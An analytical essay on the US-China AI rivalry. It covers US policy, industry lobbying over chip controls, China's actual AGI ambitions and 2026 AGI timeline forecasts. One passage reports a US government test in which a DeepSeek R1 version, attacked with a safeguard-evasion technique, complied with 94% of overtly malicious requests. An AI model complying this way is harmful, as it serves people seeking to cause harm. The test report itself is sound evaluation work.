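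Some of Trump's advisers do not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is a contest over diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use, and it calls for a different policy on chips. Officials who expect AGI within a few years want to keep chips out of China, while those competing for market share may prefer Chinese companies to depend on American chips.

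Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to technology companies, which had earned what they could under the hardware controls and wanted foreign markets. Washington has since allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

Trump's language became blunter in September 2026. On September 12 Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day, he said that America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that some guardrails might be possible but named none. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House,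 wanted "some guardrails", provided that America kept its edge over China.

Trump repeated the slogan at the United Nations on September 22. He also announced that American documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. In the long transcription in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026), he promises to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". No official transcript was available that day, and outlets' versions differ slightly, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures. Trump rejected international control as a "globalist scheme", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

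If American officials adopt the new name, "super intelligence" in a government document could mean anything from a customer-service chatbot to a machine that outthinks humanity. The speech also doesn't make clear which meaning applies in the slogan "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", which would be a large claim about a machine that outthinks humanity but an implausible one about a chatbot.

On September 26, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, Trump ruled out working with China on AI. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

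### What the companies ask for

Companies with different businesses cite the same rival and ask for different things.

| Company | Main business | What it wants, with China as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to its own models | Data centres, more government use of AI, freedom to train on copyrighted work, regulation that does not slow it down |
| Anthropic | Access to its own models | Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, measures to stop Chinese labs copying American models, exports of American AI |
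| Meta | Advertising on its social networks | Fewer state laws on AI |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Freedom to sell chips abroad |

OpenAI asks Washington for more than the other American labs do. Its comments on the administration's Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every proposal, by Transformer's count. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China at the hearing.

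OpenAI argued that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would damage America's chances in the AGI race, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). President Trump later made a similar argument when he launched the AI Action Plan, which does not directly address copyright. He said that a successful AI programme couldn't pay for every article and book it learned from, and that "China's not doing it" (reported by Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*). This argument would apply even if AGI were impossible, because it requires only a foreign competitor with lower costs.

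Meta funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft belong to an industry council that has resisted stronger export controls. Nvidia, which directly loses money on each sale the controls prevent, calls them "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

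Anthropic takes the opposite position on chips. Chhabra, its head of national security in December 2025, was one of the officials whom *Wired* connected with the 2022 controls. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. He estimated that the best American chips were around four times as capable as China's best, and that perhaps a hundred times as many were produced. He also said that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted quickly or decisively enough. He urged the Trump administration to resist pressure to allow sales of H200-class chips to China, but the government later permitted them.

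### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, describes two scenarios for the year by which the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Democracies use that lead to set rules for AI. In the second, the United States has left loopholes in the controls open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China has put them to use faster across its economy and army, and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

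Anthropic estimated that the American lead was then at least several months. It said Chinese labs were so close with so few chips because of smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). American prosecutors had charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic said Chinese labs had opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It therefore asked Washington to close the gaps in the chip controls, punish and prevent distillation, and promote American AI abroad.

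Whether those measures would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months depends on how much of China's progress they would stop. Anthropic thinks nearly all of that progress depends on American chips and models. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Phenomenal World thinks the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Anthropic answers that researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms, so ingenuity cannot replace chips for long. Both sides can explain a gap of a few months, but they disagree about how better enforcement would affect it.

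Anthropic also objects to the word "race", which it says "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It prefers to describe a continuing contest on four fronts: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. In a contest with no end, a country can fall behind and recover. But the paper's argument depends heavily on timing. Anthropic suggests that people may look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", and it repeatedly talks of locking in a lead. Without a finish line, it needs another reason why a lead in 2028 would be worth so much more than a lead in 2032. Its reason is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, a milder form of the intelligence explosion.

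Anthropic also argues that if Chinese labs were level with American ones, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments might hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese labs take fewer safety precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for evading safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

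### Belief, rivalry and lobbying

The simplest explanation for this talk is that the people doing it mean it. Some of them worried about powerful AI before it was a large business, and the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Anthropic has also turned away customers, barring companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China in September 2025. A company that only wanted favours from Washington could have asked for chip controls and kept that revenue, although Chhabra did mention the ban to the Senate, which may have helped Anthropic there.

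Aschenbrenner's career shows how hard it is to separate belief from financial interest. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he founded a hedge fund of the same name, which reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He probably believes in the rapid AI progress he is betting on, but the bet also gives him a reason to want governments to believe in it. The fund would profit from a building boom whichever country America was competing with, so his investments are little evidence of whether he is right to fear China.

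Rivalry among American companies may explain the labs' speed better than competition with China does. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Amadori and colleagues quote a stronger claim, that the existing race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States. Anthropic's warning about neck-and-neck competition supports this claim more than the company may have intended. OpenAI and Google are closer to Anthropic than any Chinese lab is, and they compete for the same customers, so the labs face pressure to release models early even without China.

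Lobbying explains why OpenAI talks to senators about Beijing, which rivalry with Google alone does not. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer. The Transformer article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom also wrote the article. The paper traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race to advance export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation.

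In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, invoked competition with China. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Two defence companies, Palantir and Scale AI, had already urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Both companies won large contracts, with Palantir's worth up to $10 billion.

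The companies also had good access to policymakers. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI and Krishnan a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally.

This record shows that talk of a race has been useful to the companies, but not that it caused the spending, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI. A lobbying document also cannot show what an executive believes, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

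Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the story of a race to lasting dominance a dangerous fiction. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of it. The evidence from lobbying supports his claim about who promotes the story, but it doesn't show that the story is false, because a claim can benefit the people who make it and still be true.

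Nvidia and Anthropic each say that their preferred chip policy will keep America ahead of China, and each policy suits the company that proposes it. They can't both be right about the same chips, but because both have a commercial interest, that interest doesn't show which one is wrong. It is a reason to check their claims against evidence from people with less at stake. The critics have relevant connections too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supported some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy, and the article discloses this.

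### What would tell the explanations apart

A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it believes when the policy it wants would cost it money. Commercial self-interest would be a poor explanation if Nvidia campaigned for stricter chip controls, or if OpenAI asked for expensive security rules that its American rivals could avoid. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is slight evidence of sincerity because it gives up revenue, but its campaign against distillation is not, since distillation lets competitors imitate its product cheaply.

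The size of the American lead probably does not drive the White House's support for speed. If the White House wanted speed because China was close behind, it should have become more willing to slow down as the gap widened. But in January 2025 Sacks treated a Chinese model that had nearly caught up as a reason to deregulate, and in September 2026 Trump treated a large American lead as a reason not to slow down.

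A law that slowed every American company equally and left Chinese companies alone would be the most revealing test of the labs' motives. Executives who mainly feared their American rivals should welcome it, because it would slow those rivals too. Executives who mainly feared China should oppose it unless they thought the American lead was long enough to give up some of it for safety. A company that used China mainly as an argument against regulation would oppose the law however long the lead was.

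The statements of September 2026 were a small version of this test. Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed slowing down even though China remained free to continue, which fits rivalry among American firms better than a conviction that losing a few months would let China dominate the century. It also fits Anthropic's view that a lead over China gives time to work on safety. But it is easy to agree in public. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". If Congress takes up a bill to slow the labs down, the fund's spending will be better evidence of what Brockman wants than Altman's statement is.

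## Whether Chinese labs and the Chinese government are pursuing AGI

The American argument for speed assumes that China is also trying to build AGI. But "China" might mean the founders of AI companies, their investors, or the Communist Party and the government it runs. Several founders say they want AGI. Investors were slower to take an interest and have put in far less than American investors. The Party and government have adopted the term, but in wording that commits them to very little.

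Statements are the weakest evidence of whether Chinese labs and the Chinese government are pursuing AGI, because a founder may be trying to impress investors and an official may be repeating a slogan. Spending is better evidence, and the use of chips is better still, because chips are scarce in China and using them for one purpose means giving up another.

### What the founders say

Several Chinese founders besides Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek name AGI as their goal. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to ChinaTalk's staged debate of early 2025. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, talks about research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". Yan Junjie of the start-up MiniMax has compared the pursuit of AGI to the Long March.

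Other prominent figures disagreed. Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, said that the most powerful AI of the time was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. The start-up 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had backed away from building its own foundation models. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical development problems and associates AGI with an American interest in philosophical questions.

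The most ambitious public statement came from Alibaba. At the company's annual conference on September 24, 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a three-stage path to superintelligence. In the first stage, AI learns from what people have written. In the second, it helps people by using tools, writing code and acting in the world. In the third, it learns directly from raw data about the physical world, retrains itself and surpasses its makers. Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only the beginning. According to Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before.

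Alibaba's new tone has an obvious commercial explanation, since the company rents out computing power. Wu told the audience that AI would become the electricity of a new era and that Alibaba Cloud would supply it. According to the introduction to Afra's article, Alibaba's shares jumped because of its cloud growth and its promise to keep investing, which probably explains the new tone better than a change of belief does. The investment itself doesn't show whether Alibaba expects AGI, since a cloud company that expected only good chatbots would also want more data centres.

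A founder's silence about AGI is just as hard to interpret. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and the authorities halted his company Ant's stock-market listing. According to Afra, large companies then stopped talking about grand visions and stressed compliance instead. A founder who kept quiet about AGI in those years may have doubted it, or may have been careful.

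The founders' idea of AGI is also more modest than some Americans assume. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. People across the Chinese labs defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several.

### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

The most detailed account of a Chinese founder's plans is a transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed. On May 20, 2026, Liang reportedly spent about four hours answering questions from investors in the company's first outside funding round. Two months later, a PDF of his supposed answers spread across the Chinese internet. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduces the text with a warning that speech-recognition software produced it, an AI edited it, and names and numbers may be wrong. Huxiu had not heard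 the recording.

Bloomberg could not verify the document either. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions. But people familiar with the matter told them that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. His frustration suggests he had said something similar, although distorted reports would have frustrated him too.

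The central claim has independent support. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June, a month before the leak, that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. The details, such as the number of chips, come only from the transcript.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes AGI as the company's sole aim and revenue as a by-product. According to Wallstreetcn's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a digest of 118 of his remarks, he passes up easy profits because he thinks AGI will be worth so much that a company should worry less about its share of the market than about its chance of reaching AGI at all. DeepSeek therefore publishes its models and sets its prices to recover the cost of the hardware in ten months.

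His route to AGI starts with language models, then adds step-by-step reasoning and agents that carry out tasks, which DeepSeek is working on now. The next step is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. He says nobody has yet found a method that works for this. He expects AI to improve itself after that, and he wants to build robots only after that stage.

Liang also wants each model to speed up work on its successor. "We are now quite certain that we need AI to help us build AGI," he says in the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. He wants a new model to be useful to DeepSeek's own researchers first and to everyone else second. He adds that the AI still works only alongside people, and he doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, though progress may stop being linear as AI takes over more of the research. AI speeding up AI research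 is the mechanism behind the intelligence explosion that Americans worry about. If the transcript is genuine, at least one leading Chinese lab is working from the same theory as Anthropic.

DeepSeek is doing so with much less compute than the leading American labs. Liang estimates that it has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what they have. He thinks this explains even the apparent gap in talent, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. DeepSeek also can't afford to buy as much expertly labelled data as its American rivals do, so about half of its core researchers are labelling data themselves.

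When an investor asked whether DeepSeek had a model to learn from, such as AT&T's Bell Labs, Liang replied that Bell Labs had not needed to make money, whereas DeepSeek did, because "the government won't give me a single cent". However, a state AI fund put 1 billion yuan into the 50 billion yuan round he was raising, enough to buy about a quarter of 1% of the company at the round's valuation. Graylin and colleagues call DeepSeek partly state-owned and say its valuation depends on the expectation that the state will support it. Even so, a stake that small is little evidence that the government is paying for a national AGI project.

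Liang also complained that far too many Chinese companies were building foundation models. He said that perhaps three companies do so in America and the resources go to them, while China spreads its resources thinly across companies that all do the same thing. He expected competition to reduce the field to three or four. By his account, then, the Chinese government was not concentrating resources in a few companies as of May 2026.

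### Robots and self-improvement

Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come by a different route from Liang's. They believe a machine has to act in the physical world to become generally intelligent, and their approach is known as embodied AI. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, described how it would work in an interview that Qian quotes. The developer builds a model that can handle language and images and predict how the physical world will respond to an action, then gives it hands and feet. The model acts, compares the result with its prediction, and learns from the difference.

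In *China's Embodied AI* (2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) present embodied AI as a critical part of China's path to AGI. CSET has also studied the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the state helped found in 2020. BIGAI openly aims at AGI, but CSET found that it had chosen not to pursue very large language models.

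Qian suspects that Chinese researchers' beliefs and circumstances have shaped each other. China has fewer advanced chips than America and far more factories, so its researchers have a good reason to favour a theory in which factories matter more. The theory also affects what counts as evidence, because China's heavy spending on robots is partly AGI research if general intelligence needs a body, and otherwise is industrial policy for a country running short of workers.

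Chinese labs are also automating their own research, without presenting this as a major advance. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, has built a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. It reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this as a contribution to the government's policy on adopting AI, whereas an American lab might well have announced it as a step towards AGI. Neither MiniMax nor the institute mentioned recursive self-improvement.

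Qian concludes that use of the word "AGI" in Chinese speeches and documents is a poor guide to how hard anyone is working on the most capable models. That weakens much of the argument over whether China is racing to build AGI, since both sides cite how often the word appears as evidence for their view.

### What investors and the state have paid for

In early 2025, Chinese investors showed little enthusiasm for AGI. Zhipu had raised $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, and Moonshot $1 billion from Alibaba, by ChinaTalk's figures, while Microsoft alone had spent $14 billion on OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that venture capitalists wanted quick returns. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, one of the best-known venture capitalists, had called believers in AGI "delusional", but after DeepSeek released R1, he said it was almost making him believe in AGI too.

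DeepSeek's 2026 funding round raised roughly $7 billion and valued the company at about $54 billion before the new money. The largest investor was its founder, Liang, who put in 20 billion yuan, or 40% of the total. Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The other investors did not have to believe in AGI to join him, because Liang told them that DeepSeek could still support itself by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped.

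These sums are small by American standards. The main comparison comes from Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, who presented it to a congressional committee in April. The table adds ChinaTalk's description of a programme that the state-owned Bank of China announced in January 2025.

| Who is spending | Commitment | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion in 2026 | $650 billion |
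| Microsoft alone | About $80 billion in 2025 | $80 billion |
| Alibaba | $53 billion over three years | About $18 billion |
| Bank of China's AI programme | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |

On average, the four American companies each plan to spend about nine times as much in 2026 as Alibaba spends in a year. The Bank of China's programme equals about 4% of the four companies' combined planned spending, and it also covers robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and drones. A separate $138 billion national venture-capital fund has robotics among its main targets. ChinaTalk's sceptic doubts that state banks, which prefer safe and mature technology, would risk money on AGI research.

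The table is better evidence of how much each country can spend than of whether it wants AGI. American data centres also run advertising systems and ordinary business software, so companies would spend much of the $650 billion on building them even if nobody believed in AGI. Chinese companies have less capital, and export controls keep them from buying many of the chips they would like, so they might spend far more without these limits.

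### AGI in Chinese policy

The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics, as Matthew Johnson points out in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, sees this as the start of a steady progression towards an explicit goal. But policy in those years favoured facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation. According to ChinaTalk, the government's AI "megaproject" distributed about $300 million among dozens of small research projects.

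In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Party's top leadership, the Politburo, called for the development of 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The industry ministry then made it a theme of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The ministry's project descriptions called for data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, which is very few for training a leading model. City and provincial governments were keener. In May 2023, Beijing's city government published measures for pooling compute, funding research on large models and "exploring new paths toward AGI", and the province of Anhui adopted a three-year plan. Much of the detail in these local programmes concerned applications such as healthcare and urban management.

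Xi Jinping returned to AI in April 2025, three months after the release of R1, and told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Johnson calls this a tacit endorsement of AGI, but the phrase would suit almost any important technology. It is more telling that the professor who briefed the Politburo at that session, Zheng Nanning, takes AGI seriously. He thinks it requires machines that sense their physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust, instead of only processing data.

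In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy and notes that America has nothing like it. Johnson thinks the initiative confirmed that the leadership treats AGI as a goal. But the passages he quotes are about AI agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", and none of them contains the Chinese term for AGI. Matt Sheehan, another specialist in Chinese AI policy, has a reading that needs fewer assumptions. He observed that the document does not give AGI as the reason for spreading AI and pays fairly little attention to frontier AI.

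The term did appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates the plan as saying that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is right only if one discounts the research topic of 2017. Qian points out that the plan's next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models. The drafters evidently distinguished between the two, which makes it harder to argue that officials simply mean a versatile chatbot by the term.

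Still, the *15th Five-Year Plan* promises little on AGI. An online commentary, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in its 140 pages. The plan calls for "unconventional measures to drive decisive breakthroughs" in computer chips and other critical technologies, but the AI entry in its list of frontier science goals covers chips, software, model design and safety, not AGI. The closest goal, listed under brain research, is to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Trivium suggests that officials may doubt whether making language models ever larger is the only way to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

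### Where the chips go

A government that wanted AGI quickly would probably gather its best chips in a few very large clusters and let its strongest labs use them. American companies already run data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. China has spread its chips widely, partly because local officials competed to build data centres. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes officials building them to meet targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or any demand. The five-year plan gives the central government more say over where computing capacity goes, but the purpose seems to be to stop waste.

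The plan also calls for a national system to monitor and schedule computing power and for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale" clusters, which are still well short of construction. For now the increases are more ordinary. The city of Beijing wants to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing in the second half of 2026, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI* (Deng, 2026). If that figure uses the usual measure for AI training, it equals roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. That is more than three times what DeepSeek reportedly has, but the city has many other users to serve.

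Chinese labs rely on a mix of foreign and domestic chips. Graylin and colleagues heard repeatedly in Shanghai that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that the labs still train most of their frontier models on recent Nvidia chips, which they access through partners abroad. Zhipu has trained one version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting as many as 8,192 of them in a single system, and it expects to make 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. As the supply grows, Beijing may within a few years have a real choice about whether to concentrate it.

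After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted imports of them to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese labs were desperate for compute, and the restriction limited their access to some of the best chips available. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would be very unlikely to do this. The choice is more plausible if Beijing expected a contest lasting decades, in which depending on an American supplier would be a greater danger than a shortage of compute. The restriction is strong evidence that Beijing was not in a hurry, though it doesn't show that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

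### The dispute over Beijing's intent

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most dealt with routine applications, but a significant number concerned technologies that might lead to AGI, and the study concluded that China's claims to be working towards it were genuine. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, from May 2025, goes further and states that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI, a goal it attributes to Chinese companies, institutes and the national government. The scientific papers are good evidence of what scientists are pursuing but weaker evidence of the national government's aims, because the government funds research on many things, including fusion reactors and asteroid defence, without making the country's future depend on any of them.

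Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many industries, rather than to achieve AGI. He sees China competing to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and put AI into cars, robots and other machines. The Brookings commentary makes the same argument. American Affairs, a policy journal, likewise finds that the most influential view in China is that AI is something like electricity.

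Chan's explanation leaves room for doubt about his conclusion, because he attributes China's approach partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. To the extent that the shortage explains the approach, it doesn't show what Chinese labs would prefer to do. A lab that makes its models efficient because it lacks chips might try to build AGI with much more computing power as soon as it had enough of them.

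Johnson's best point is that Beijing can pursue applications and AGI together. Applications earn money and public support for frontier research, which in turn produces better applications. A policy of putting AI into factories and hospitals can therefore also be a way of pursuing AGI. This is plausible, but it makes his claim difficult to test, since almost any spending on AI would count as evidence for it. Cases where the two aims conflict and the government has to put one first would be more useful evidence.

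In those cases, Beijing has mostly put other goals first. It restricted the H200 because it put building a domestic chip industry ahead of faster training. In 2023 it made Baidu wait months for a licence to release its chatbot to the public, because it wanted content rules in place first. Graylin and colleagues report that the Party judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. With youth unemployment at 19%, a provincial governor might not welcome AI that can do office work as well as a graduate. An ageing population is a reason to want more automation, but mainly robots that can do manual work and care for the old.

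ChinaTalk judged in early 2025 that the sceptic had the stronger case in its debate, especially on government policy, but that the question was flawed because it assumed founders, investors and officials all wanted the same thing. Some of the evidence since then favours the believer. Alibaba has endorsed superintelligence, DeepSeek has found investors, and AGI has appeared in a five-year plan. In August 2026, CNAS considered four interpretations of China's intentions and concluded that a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four fitted best. It found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but did not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never would. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits the documents and the treatment of chips better than either of the stronger claims.

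By the strict definition, a race also requires China to speed up because it believes America is trying to reach AGI first. DeepSeek may be doing that, although Liang talks more about the chance of succeeding than about beating anyone. The government is clearly speeding up its work on chips in response to America. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make nearly the whole supply chain Chinese, and he says it accelerated with the American restrictions on Huawei and the export controls of 2022 and 2023. Officials can want a domestic supply chain without believing in AGI, but they would also have the factories if they came to believe in it later.

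### Signs of a change

The clearest sign would be a decision to concentrate compute. The government might move from studying ultra-large clusters to building one, or take chips from provincial data centres and cloud companies and assign them to one or two labs. One well-known American scenario had China centralising its AI effort by mid-2026, which did not happen. A very large cluster alone would be weak evidence, because it could also serve millions of chatbot users. It would matter more who received the computing time and whether they used it to train a single enormous model.

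Beijing could also start letting in every Nvidia chip it can get, reversing its policy on the H200. That would suggest that it now valued compute this year more than self-sufficiency later. A large state investment in one lab, with no demand for revenue, would be a similar sign. The billion yuan for DeepSeek was too small and came with too many commercial investors to count as one.

Secrecy would be harder to interpret. In his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi presented openness as central to China's approach to AI. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, read this as an implicit rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. That month Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering restricting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Lab leaders in Shanghai said they had felt no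 pressure to stop publishing their weights. The government might impose such limits because it had come to see the models as strategic weapons, or only to stop foreigners from profiting from them. A company may close its models simply to charge for them, which is how the lab leaders explained Alibaba's decision to keep some of its models closed.

A Chinese government plan that defined AGI as human-level performance, set a date for it and made a ministry responsible for it would be much stronger evidence that the government is pursuing AGI than another promise to explore it. But the labs could make a lot of progress before any such plan appeared. MiniMax's use of AI to write most of its code did not depend on the five-year plan mentioning AGI. The earliest evidence of a Chinese attempt at an intelligence explosion might be a shorter gap between one model and the next.

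## What current AGI forecasts say and why they disagree

Forecasts published in 2026 put the arrival of AGI as early as 2027 and as late as the second half of this century. The forecasters disagree about how AI will progress, but they are also answering different questions, and the dates alone don't show which of these explains the gap between two forecasts.

Researchers call a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone a timeline. A complete timeline defines the milestone, gives a probability for each date, and states the conditions under which those probabilities hold, for example that no government orders a pause. News reports usually give only a year. Someone who says "AGI by 2030" may be nearly certain of it, may think it has a 50% chance, or may only think that 2030 is the most likely single year.

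### Why a median can mislead

The year in a headline about an AGI forecast is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Each gave more than a median date for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

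| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree much more about how late AGI could arrive than about how early. Their 10% dates are five months apart, their medians 26 months, and their 90% dates 40 years. They would give nearly the same advice to someone who has to be ready for an early arrival, but not to someone deciding whether to train as a programmer.

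Lifland's dates are also lopsided. He leaves 31 months between his 10% date and his median, and almost 41 years between his median and his 90% date, because progress might stall for decades but AGI can't arrive before the forecast is made. In a forecast skewed this way, the most likely year comes well before the median. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. That November, they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later.

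### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth survey wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

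The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year this would happen if it did.

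The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. The median expert's forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

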